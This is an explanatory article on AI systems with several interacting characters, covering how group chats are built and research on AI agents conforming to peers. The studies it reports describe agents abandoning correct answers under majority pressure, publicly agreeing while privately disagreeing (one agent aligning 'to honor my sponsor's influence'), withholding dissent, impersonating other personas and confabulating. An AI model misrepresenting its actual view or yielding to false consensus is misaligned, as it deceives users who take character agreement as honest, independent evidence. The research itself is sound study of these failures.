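# AI systems with several interacting characters: how the characters influence one another and the user

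## What a multi-persona system is and how it works

A multi-persona system is an AI system in which two or more characters speak in the same conversation with at least one user. A user might ask a historian and a sceptical engineer about nuclear power in one chat, or play through an adventure story with a crew of four. The characters respond to both the user and one another. People use such systems for role-play, companionship, study groups and brainstorming, and researchers use similar ones to imitate focus groups.

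Every character's words come from a language model, a program trained to continue text. A persona is the description (name, traits, history, way of speaking) that the model has to follow. In most systems it is text in the model's prompt, according to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), so adding a new persona doesn't require retraining the model. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes personas that stand for a demographic group, those of well-known figures, and those that a system adapts to one user over time. A character is a persona as it appears in a conversation, speaking under its own name. The context is the text a language model reads before it writes its next message, and it normally includes what the other characters have said.

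Multi-persona systems are closely related to multi-agent systems, in which several agents (language models with a role or task) divide up a piece of work and the user may see only the result. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) distinguishes multi-agent work, which concerns how to split and coordinate tasks, from multi-persona work, which concerns what users see and who appears to be talking. Because the mechanics overlap considerably, studies of task agents can provide some evidence about characters. The group chats that OpenAI added to ChatGPT fall outside the definition, because OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes several people talking with a single AI.

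### An early product: Character.AI's group chat

Character.AI, a service for conversations with fictional and historical personalities, let users chat with several characters at once from early on. In June 2023, Axios' *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun* (2023) mentioned chats between a user and a cast of characters. The feature was then called Rooms. Digital Trends' *How to make a group chat in Character.AI* explains that a user chose the characters and, optionally, a topic, and the characters began talking among themselves. The user could join in, or press a pause button so that the characters spoke only in answer to the user.

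In October 2023 the company replaced Rooms with Character Group Chat, which Eliaçık (2023), in *Imagination meets interaction in Character Group Chat*, described as a mobile feature for paying subscribers. Quartz reported that a chat held up to five characters and five people. At launch, according to McKay in *Character.AI Introduces New Group Chats Feature*, users had to tap a character's icon to get a reply, and characters could react only to the most recent message. These limits restricted how characters could influence one another. Characters could not continue an exchange without the user choosing each speaker, and a character could not take into account, for example, that three others had already agreed.

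### One round of conversation

Later systems automate the choice of speaker and pass on much more of the conversation. In a typical round, the user writes a message, and the program adds it to a transcript that all the characters share. The program then picks the next speaker and sends that character's persona and the transcript to the language model as context. The model writes a reply, which the program adds to the transcript under the character's name, so the next character's context includes it.

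Suppose a user named Dana shares a chat with Ines, whose persona is a blunt former estate agent, and Tobias, whose persona is a cautious librarian. Dana writes that her landlord wants to raise her rent by a fifth and asks whether she should move. The program picks Ines, who answers, "Move. He'll do it again next year." It then picks Tobias, who answers, "Ines is right about next year, but read your lease before you pack." Dana replies that the lease runs until June, and the program picks Ines again. The contexts for these three turns differ as follows.

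| Part of the context | Ines's first reply | Tobias's reply | Ines's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Ines | Tobias | Ines |
| Dana's question about the rent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ines's advice to move | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tobias's advice to read the lease | No | No | Yes |
| Dana's answer about June | No | No | Yes |

Only Ines's first reply is free of influence from the other character. Tobias opens with a concession, which he could make only because her message was in his context. If the program had picked him first, he would have answered the question alone, and Ines would have read his caution before giving her own opinion.

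*One Model, All Roles* (2026), which trains a model on group conversations with copies of itself, puts the same arrangement into notation. The message of participant *i* at turn *t* depends on two inputs:

y_i^t = f_θ(c^t, p_i)

Here f_θ is the model, c^t is the group conversation so far and p_i is the participant's role. All participants share the same model and conversation, so any difference between Tobias and Ines has to come from p_i. The role text stays the same length as the conversation grows, which is one reason to worry about persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned persona. In this system, all participants write at once and see each other's messages only at the next turn, which removes the advantage of speaking first, but only for one turn.

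Programs choose the next speaker in different ways. SillyTavern's *Group Chats*, a manual page for a role-play chat program, describes one set of rules. The program activates any characters named in the last message. Others join in with a probability that the user sets on a "talkativeness" scale from 0 to 100%, with a default of 50%. If no character qualifies, the program picks one at random. An alternative setting has characters speak in list order. A talkative character fills more of the transcript that everyone else reads, so the talkativeness setting probably affects whose views carry weight as well as how lively the chat feels.

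Other designs let a model choose the next speaker. *AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for interactive stories in which a "scene manager" picks the next speaker and gives a reason. It can also change the scene, introduce a new character or end the episode. A second model then writes the reply from the chosen character's profile and current motivation, the other characters' profiles, and the history.

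Choosing the right character to speak next is hard. In *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) collected role-play conversations among three people and tried to predict the next speaker, which random guessing gets right 33.3% of the time. When each character decided separately whether to speak, accuracy was only 36.5%. A small model used only to name the next speaker reached 54.4%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, since more than one person could often have spoken. Newer models still have trouble with a related task, identifying whom a message addresses. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested this on scripts of Chinese television dramas. GPT-5 mini named exactly the right people for 73% of lines, and for 79% when the prompt described how the people were related. In a group chat, this kind of error leads a character to respond to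 a remark meant for someone else.

The model keeps nothing between calls. *Systematizing LLM Persona Design* (Sun and Wu, 2025) cites this and the limited context size as the reasons companion products need a separate memory store. Each character may have its own store, or the whole cast may share one. If a user tells one character something in private and another character mentions it a week later, those two characters share a store.

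### Three ways to build it

The round above calls the same model once for each character. A developer can also have one model write all the parts in a single reply, or use a different model for each character. These designs differ in what the characters share, including weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Build | Weights | Personas | Transcript | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes all parts in one reply | Same | All in one context | Same | Same |
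| One model, a separate call for each character | Same | Usually one per call, sometimes all | Same | Shared or separate |
| A different model for each character | Different | Usually one per call, sometimes all | Same | Shared or separate |

Agreement between two characters is good evidence when they are independent, which here means that an error by one gives no reason to expect the same error from the other. If the characters are copies of one source, the second adds little to what the first said.

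Generating all the characters in a single reply takes the least computation and makes them the least independent. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early version for solving tasks, in which the model invents a few suitable participants, has a lead persona propose an answer, writes the others' feedback and revises the answer. The participants all have the same knowledge.

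Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much a conversation changes when its characters are run separately. They used 90 social scenarios with two characters, each with a private goal, and ran them on GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both now well out of date. In one condition, a single model saw both goals and wrote the whole dialogue. In another, each character had its own model call and saw only its own goal. GPT-4 then scored how far the characters achieved their goals, and the single model's characters scored clearly higher. They always reached a deal in bargaining scenes, while separately run characters tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. In a third condition, the calls stayed separate but each character could see the other's goal and secrets. This raised scores to about the single model's level in a cooperative task, finding a mutual friend, but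 not in bargaining.

Characters are therefore more agreeable when one model call writes all of them than when each has its own call and its own private information. The study had no user and only two characters per scene, but its main finding should apply to any design in which one call writes both sides of an argument. Putting all the personas into one context can also blur them. By default, SillyTavern includes only the active speaker's description, and its manual warns that joining all the descriptions can leave characters confused about themselves or merge their personalities.

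Separate calls on one model solve part of the problem. Each character can have its own persona and secrets, and personas do change what the model writes. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 open-ended questions from real users to seven models, with and without personas, and counted the distinct categories of opinion in the answers. When each persona answered alone, detailed personas raised the count by 46%. When five personas discussed the question over three rounds and could read one another, the gain was only 15%. The discussion instructions were neutral and did not ask for agreement. The comparison is rough because 20 personas answered alone, while only five took part in each discussion. Personas also increased the average distance between opinions by about the same amount in both settings (13.6% and 11.9%). Still, the difference in categories suggests that a shared transcript reduces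 some of the variety that personas create. Longer descriptions may not restore it, since a single sentence naming an occupation already produced most of the gain in average distance on most models.

Using different models sounds like the proper fix, and it helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items in which they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth, with a standard formula from survey statistics:

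n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation the formula gives k, and with perfect correlation it gives 1. The measured average was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, well short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

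A group chat is more likely to have two or three characters than nine. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. For two characters, the same formula gives 1.7 independent voices at the lowest correlation and 1.2 at the highest. The choice of models therefore matters, but a developer who picks two from different companies may still get models that make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

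*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, and notes that some questions may have leaked into the training data. None of the models played a character in the classification or forecasting tests, and personas might make their answers somewhat more varied. The models also did not read one another's answers, so the overlap existed before a shared transcript could add to it.

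### Routes of influence

In a conversation of this kind, influence can take four routes:

- Character to character. One character's message enters another's context and changes what it writes, as when Tobias concedes that Ines is right about next year.
- Group to user. Several characters address the user and agree, or visibly disagree, and the user's beliefs or feelings shift.
- User to characters. Whatever the user writes goes into the shared transcript. If Dana says she has already decided to move, every later reply by either character takes that as given or has to argue against it.
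- An exchange that the user watches. The characters talk to each other, and the user sees one of them argue, give way or change its mind. Rooms worked like this, and so does SillyTavern's automatic mode, in which characters continue without any input from the user.

These routes affect one another. When a user gives in to the group and writes a message agreeing with it, the characters then read that message too.

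Much of social psychology's standard account of why people follow groups goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length, a task that hardly anyone gets wrong alone. The others in the room were working for Asch, and in 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with them in about a third of those rounds, although roughly a quarter of participants never did. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their former level. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had thought the group must be right, and others said they had not wanted to stand out. Psychologists call the first reason informational influence, which means accepting what others say "as evidence about reality", a definition quoted in *Multi-Agents are Social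 Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The second is normative influence, the wish to meet others' expectations in order to fit in or avoid disapproval.

For characters, both terms can only describe patterns in what a model writes. A model may give way to a majority because it treats the majority as evidence, or because it continues the text the way polite conversations usually go. The reply looks the same in either case, so experiments need some care to separate the two. The terms apply directly to users, but Song and colleagues point out that agents, unlike people in a group, may not each bring separate knowledge. A developer can run any number of agents on one source of data, and the number that hold an opinion then has no bearing on whether it is true.

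People may feel social pressure even from software. Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber studied how people respond socially to computers in *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), long before language models. Experienced computer users worked through a lesson with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different one did, much as people soften their criticism of someone who is in the room. In a further experiment with recorded voices, participants responded to two voices as separate actors even when both came from the same machine.

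## How one character yields to the others

A language model continues the text in its context, so once Ines has told Dana to move, a reply that agrees with Ines becomes more likely. Researchers usually test this effect by asking a model a question, showing it several peers who all give the same wrong answer, and asking again. This method doesn't show whether the model is responding to the peers or only to an answer it has read several times.

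In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested whether models yield to a repeated wrong answer even when no peer states it. They tested six small open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). After each model had answered a question, they inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. When the lines had no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% after a plain request to double-check. Labelling the lines with speakers such as "Person 1" lowered the figure to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. When the lines named an answer option that did not exist, only 15.2% of correct answers changed, so the effect depended largely on the wrong answer being one of the available options.

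When small models answer factual questions, then, a character yields mainly because a claim is already in the transcript, regardless of who made it. Models may learn this habit from the text they are first trained on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant, sharply reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

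### Persuasion, compliance and instability

Suppose Tobias first advises Dana to stay and later agrees with Ines that Dana should move. His message in the chat would be the same under three different explanations. Ines may have persuaded him, in which case he would now give the same advice in private. He may have only said he agreed. Or his answer may have been unstable from the start and would have changed even if no one had argued with him.

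*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each pattern is. Five copies of GPT-4o answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When the copies disagreed, each one answered again from the same starting point in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases.

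| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with no peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Peers' answers without reasons | 960 | 18.5% |
| Peers' reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Nothing (no change in any condition) | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

Fewer than one in ten changes required arguments, and the largest group occurred without peers. The share that changed without peers varied greatly between models. On the same test, it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Counting every change as conformity therefore overstates conformity, by an amount that depends on the model.

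Yielding can also improve an answer. Of the 960 changes that followed peers' bare answers, 349 went from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong. The 487 changes that required the peers' reasoning had slightly worse results, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found wrong peers do more harm than right peers do good. Hao and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o when at least one peer had the right answer. About half of the agents that gave a stable wrong answer when alone had no peer with the right one.

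A model that adopts its peers' answers when they give no reasons may be treating those answers as evidence (informational influence) or trying to fit in (normative influence). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto et al., 2026) separates the two by asking models whether a group should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Four of the six sided with their peers more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in a later evaluation. Five models also conformed more when their peers had supposedly seen the room, which indicates informational influence. Only Llama 3.1 8B reacted to neither kind of pressure.

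Characters in a group chat always speak under their own names, and usually to others they will meet again. Both conditions encourage conformity, and the study found that a continuing relationship raised it in most of the models.

### Persona inconstancy in 2024

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) made an early attempt to compare private and public views in groups of personas. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, now far out of date, and gave each of five agents a nationality. They asked the agents questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. Each agent answered in private, discussed the question with the others while a manager program chose who spoke, and then answered in private again.

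In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, the dissenter changed its private answer 46% of the time, and in 88% of those cases it moved to the group's final answer. But agents in the majority also changed their answers 31% of the time, as did 15% of agents in groups that had agreed from the start, so pressure from being outnumbered explains only part of the 46%. Dissenters who kept their private answer had voiced a different one in the discussion about half the time, which looks like they were only outwardly complying.

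An ally made little difference to the agents, whereas a single ally made a large difference in Asch's experiments. With two agents against three, 44% of the minority still changed their opinions. When all five agents began with different opinions, 74% changed. Baltaji and colleagues suggested that a model does not clearly separate its own role from the rest of its context, so each opinion influences it roughly in proportion to how often that opinion appears. The speaker-free results two years later fit that explanation well.

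The agent that opened a discussion often voiced a different opinion from its private one, even though no one had argued with it yet and it knew only the other agents' nationalities. It may have anticipated their views, but the study didn't control for how much an agent's answers vary anyway, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, just listing the cast in a prompt could change a character's first line.

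The study also found two rarer failures:

- Confabulation: an agent's final private opinion matched neither its own first answer nor anything said in the discussion. This happened in 1.1% of answers after debates and 1.6% after collaborative discussions.
- Impersonation: an agent spoke as a different nationality. In one debate the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent". The rate was about one message in 200 in collaborative discussions. For debates, whose instructions told agents to stand by their beliefs and personas, the paper gives two inconsistent figures, 0.018% and one in 2,000, both much lower.

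Impersonation resembles echoing, in which an agent drops its role and mirrors its partner, though here it appeared in fairly short discussions.

### BenchForm and the size of the majority

Free discussion makes it hard to control how many agents hold each view. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used scripts instead. Their benchmark, BenchForm, puts one tested agent in a group with six scripted ones, and the tested agent answers last. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and five protocols:

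- Raw: the agent answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: the other six first give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: the other six first give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the six are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last.
- Doubt: the six are wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last.

The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 series, all now old. For the three misleading protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly in the group.

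| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

Peers with a good record misled four of these five models more than peers with no record did. In the Doubt protocol, the peers are right in the final round, so an agent that errs has refused to follow them. The benchmark counts this as conformity, although distrust would be a better word.

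Weng and colleagues then varied how many of the six scripted agents agreed. Under Doubt, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% when all six agreed to 32.6% when only three did. The step from six to five made a particularly large difference, much as a single dissenter did in Asch's experiments. Under Trust, Qwen2 72B's conformity rate instead rose from about 30% with a unanimous group to 39.9% when one agent dissented.

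Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse, but their design allows another explanation. The dissenter gave the right answer in the final round but had been wrong in the earlier ones, so its support may have made that answer less credible. A character who has often been wrong may likewise make the others less likely to accept a right answer by supporting it.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers were often no more effective than five at changing a model's answer. The models moved readily towards answers close to their own but hardly at all towards distant ones. A few characters who each suggest a small change could therefore shift another character further than a large group that demands that it reverse its position.

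Asking a model why it changed is little help. When Weng and colleagues questioned agents that had conformed, Llama 3 70B reported the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### Silent dissent inside the model

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for the abandoned view in the model's internal activity. They used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia?" To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody in the conversation writes. The model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer such as "Rome", and the model answered again.

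Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens at the moment the second answer began. This method translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words the model is poised to produce. They checked whether the unstated link ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity, so a score of zero means the link ranked in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated entity did. In a follow-up, they hid the model's first answer from it.

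| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Trace in those that gave in | Gave in, own answer hidden | Trace in those that gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three models, agents that stated the majority's answer still computed the premise behind their original answer. Llama showed a clear trace of the premise only when its earlier answer was hidden. In the two Qwen models, the premise also remained usable. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it, the original answer returned in 41% of tests on the smaller Qwen and 19% on the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity instead. Strengthening the premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

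Ni and Zou do not treat the trace as proof of belief, and its absence also proves little. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular link, the original link almost disappeared in three of the models, although nothing had persuaded them. The study used only facts that the model knew, which made up under 10% of the pool. Three of the four models never gave in on the easy capital-city questions, so most of the evidence comes from less familiar facts about people's birthplaces and universities.

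A character normally sees its own earlier messages, but it loses them once a chat outgrows the context. In Character.AI's 2023 group chat, where characters saw only the latest message, this would have happened almost at once. In the follow-up, Qwen3.5-4B rarely conformed when its earlier answer was in the context, but almost always did when it wasn't. This comparison was exploratory and Llama moved in the opposite direction, so developers would have to test the particular model they use.

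### Private objections and public agreement

Another approach is to write an agent's private view into its prompt. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, such as a return to the office or a neighbourhood rule against gas-powered leaf blowers, 16 of 20 agents privately objected to the policy and four supported it. After two rounds of discussion, YS counted the objectors whose public statements were neutral or supportive.

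The result was 64% to 94%, depending on the model. However, the objectors' prompt gave them the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in" and described why most people seemed to be in favour. An agent that hid its objection was following its prompt, so these figures cannot show that conformity arises from the conversation itself. YS also ran the test without the goal or the description, and those results are more informative.

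| Model | Full prompt | Both components removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 91.6% |

YS overstates its findings when it concludes that conformity is emergent and that the lower figures rule out instruction-following. The shorter prompt still described who backed the policy, the scenarios were meant to put social pressure on dissenters, and the four supporters had a separate instruction to voice their support. The scoring relied on a keyword search and also counted cautious, neutral remarks as conformity. When people rescored 100 GPT-4o mini scenarios, they found more conformity than the keyword search had, so the scoring did not inflate that model's result.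 The experiment does show that many agents leave an assigned objection unspoken when the setting discourages it, even with no direct instruction to fit in.

An open objection from one agent seldom changed this. YS inserted a message voicing serious concerns and asking whether anyone else felt the same. Opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in no more than 26% for any other model.

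*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its agents were never told to agree or fit in. Two agents with professional roles discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript. At every turn, each made a public statement and an off-the-record one that the other would never see. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.5 397B.

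When the agents had only their roles, one agent's public and private positions differed in 2.8% of turns. When that agent also had a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant, they differed in 39.9%. One agent explained off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". The rate varied by model and was about 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

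What a model writes in the off-the-record channel is still an answer to a prompt, and it may be more candid because confidential remarks usually are. The difference between public and off-the-record answers still matters for a group of characters, because two characters with a debt or a romance between them may agree in front of the user on something that one of them would dispute alone.

### What discussion loses when dissent stays hidden

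If the agent that stays quiet is right, the group loses a chance to correct itself. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that loss using tasks in which each agent holds different clues that must be combined to find the answer. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Mixtral, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8. In each round, an agent posted a recommendation and at most one clue, and the researchers separately asked for its answer in private.

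Their mathematical model uses three rates:

- c, the withholding rate: how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a, the internalization rate: how often an agent that does so also gives the majority's answer in private.
- γ, the net correction rate: how far open disagreement moves agents from wrong answers to right ones, after subtracting moves in the other direction.

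Suppose nearly everyone in the group is wrong. In each round, the small share of agents with the right private answer is multiplied by

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The term c × a is the loss from agents who go along and come to agree, and (1 − c) × γ is the gain from those who speak up. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger, which means that c has to stay below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

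With Mansuri and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical value c* is about 0.55, so a correct minority can win if its members speak up a little under half the time. If a is zero, agents comply in words only and c* is 1, so the group does not get locked into an error as long as some agents voice dissent. Lasting errors come from agents who adopt the answer they have repeated.

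The experiments broadly support this. The further withholding rose above a group's own critical value, the less discussion improved on a simple vote. This held on three of four benchmarks and was unclear on the fourth. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to withhold every time, the benefit of discussion almost vanished. Forcing them never to withhold helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

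Models that reason before answering withheld less information overall, but they privately adopted the majority's answer more often and shared mainly the clues that supported their own choice. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

The private answers are again responses to a question and may not reflect any belief. The threshold applies only when each agent sees at least three others, so it does not apply to a chat with two characters.

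### Characters with strong written personalities

Most agents in these experiments had no personality beyond a name, a job or a nationality. Some evidence suggests that a character written as stubborn or contrary may resist better. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), advisers given risk attitudes and broader beliefs rarely revised their core positions, even after acknowledging the others' arguments. In BenchForm, prompts that described an independent thinker raised the share of questions that Llama 3 70B answered correctly in all three conditions (alone, under Trust and under Doubt) from 28.6% to 40.0%. The share for Qwen2 72B rose from 57.6% to 68.6%.

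The wording of a character's personality probably affects how easily it yields to the others. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites earlier work in which the narrative framing of a task explained several times more of an agent's behaviour than its persona did. The persona effects that persisted when the story changed came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. "Asks for proof before changing her mind" may therefore keep Ines from yielding better than "strong-willed" would, though nobody has compared such descriptions in a group chat.

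The characters' relationships in the script could affect who yields as much as their temperaments do. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 experiment in which people accepted an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from an opposing one. The paper reports that conformity in models also depends on group identity. In an adventure story, members of one crew might defer to each other and ignore a rival who is right. A developer could measure such patterns with a metric from *From Single to Societal* (2025), the share of cases in which an agent with one persona adopts the stance of an agent with another. The developer could calculate it in both directions for every pair in a cast.

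The number of characters who agree should matter less in a small cast. In Ni and Zou's tests, a single peer asserting a wrong answer swayed at most 10% of agents. But Hu and Qu found that repeating one wrong answer can be more persuasive than adding new speakers, so one insistent character may be as persuasive as several.

None of the experiments included a user in the discussion, so what happens when the user takes a side is untested. Most used questions with correct answers or a choice between two options, and none tested how a character with a long history and a distinctive voice yields on matters of taste, loyalty or feeling. BenchForm and the persona inconstancy study used systems that developers have long since replaced, and even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer the newest. Their successors may not behave the same way, since every recent study found large differences between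 models.

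## How a whole group tips into one position

When one character switches to another's position, the next to speak reads a transcript with one more character supporting it. These switches can build on each other until the whole group agrees, sometimes on a position its members would not have reached if they had started evenly split. Physicists describe a similar process in magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the rest, and their equations fit large groups of language models surprisingly well.

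*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The study covered nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. The models were small or fast ones from 2024 and 2025, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

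A single number describes the state of the group:

m = (N_a − N_b) / N

Here N_a and N_b are the numbers of agents supporting the first and second opinion, and N is the size of the group. If everyone supports the first opinion, m is 1. If everyone supports the second, it is −1, and an even split gives 0. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent picked the first opinion followed the same S-shaped curve:

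P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P(m) rises from 0 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. An agent with β = 0 picks at random, while one with a very large β nearly always joins the larger side. The parameter h is the agent's own leaning, and it is positive if the agent favours the first opinion. With h = 0.1, an agent is equally likely to pick either opinion when 55% of the group opposes its leaning. De Marzo and colleagues estimated h from answers given in front of a group, so it may differ from the preference an agent would state alone.

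### When a group can stay stuck

Suppose the agents lean towards the first opinion, but most of them currently support the second. The share supporting the first is (1 + m)/2. If updating agents pick the first opinion more often than that, the share grows, and if they pick it less often, the share shrinks. The group stops moving where the two are equal, which simplifies to:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

When β is above 1 and h is small, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable, one near agreement on each opinion. The third lies between them and is a tipping point, so a group drifts towards whichever stable state is on its side. As h grows, the tipping point moves closer to the stable state that goes against the agents' leaning, until the two meet and disappear. After that, the group can only settle on the opinion it favours.

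At the value of h where they meet, the curve on the right of the equation just touches the straight line on the left, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²), and tanh equals m at this point, which gives β(1 − m²) = 1. The solution on the unfavoured side is m = −s, where:

s = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting m = −s back into the equation and undoing the tanh (the inverse function is artanh) gives −artanh(s) = β(h_c − s), and therefore:

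h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

A group can stay stuck in the position opposite its own leaning if β is above 1 and the leaning, in either direction, is weaker than h_c. For β = 2, s is about 0.71 and h_c is about 0.27. The table compares a leaning weaker than h_c with a stronger one.

| Agents (of 50) on the favoured side | Share of the group | Chance of picking that side, h = 0.1 | Chance of picking that side, h = 0.4 |
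|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.83 |

With h = 0.1, an agent facing a unanimous opposing group switches to its favoured side with a probability of only about 0.03. If four of the 50 agents happen to switch anyway, the chance of an agent picking the favoured side is 5%, which is less than the 8% who already support it, so their number tends to fall again. The group settles with about 48 members on the side they lean against, even though the same agents would pick their favoured side 60% of the time if the group were evenly split. The tipping point is at about 20 supporters of the favoured side. With h = 0.4, the chance of picking the favoured side is higher than the share of agents already on it in every row, so the group returns to that side even from unanimous opposition.

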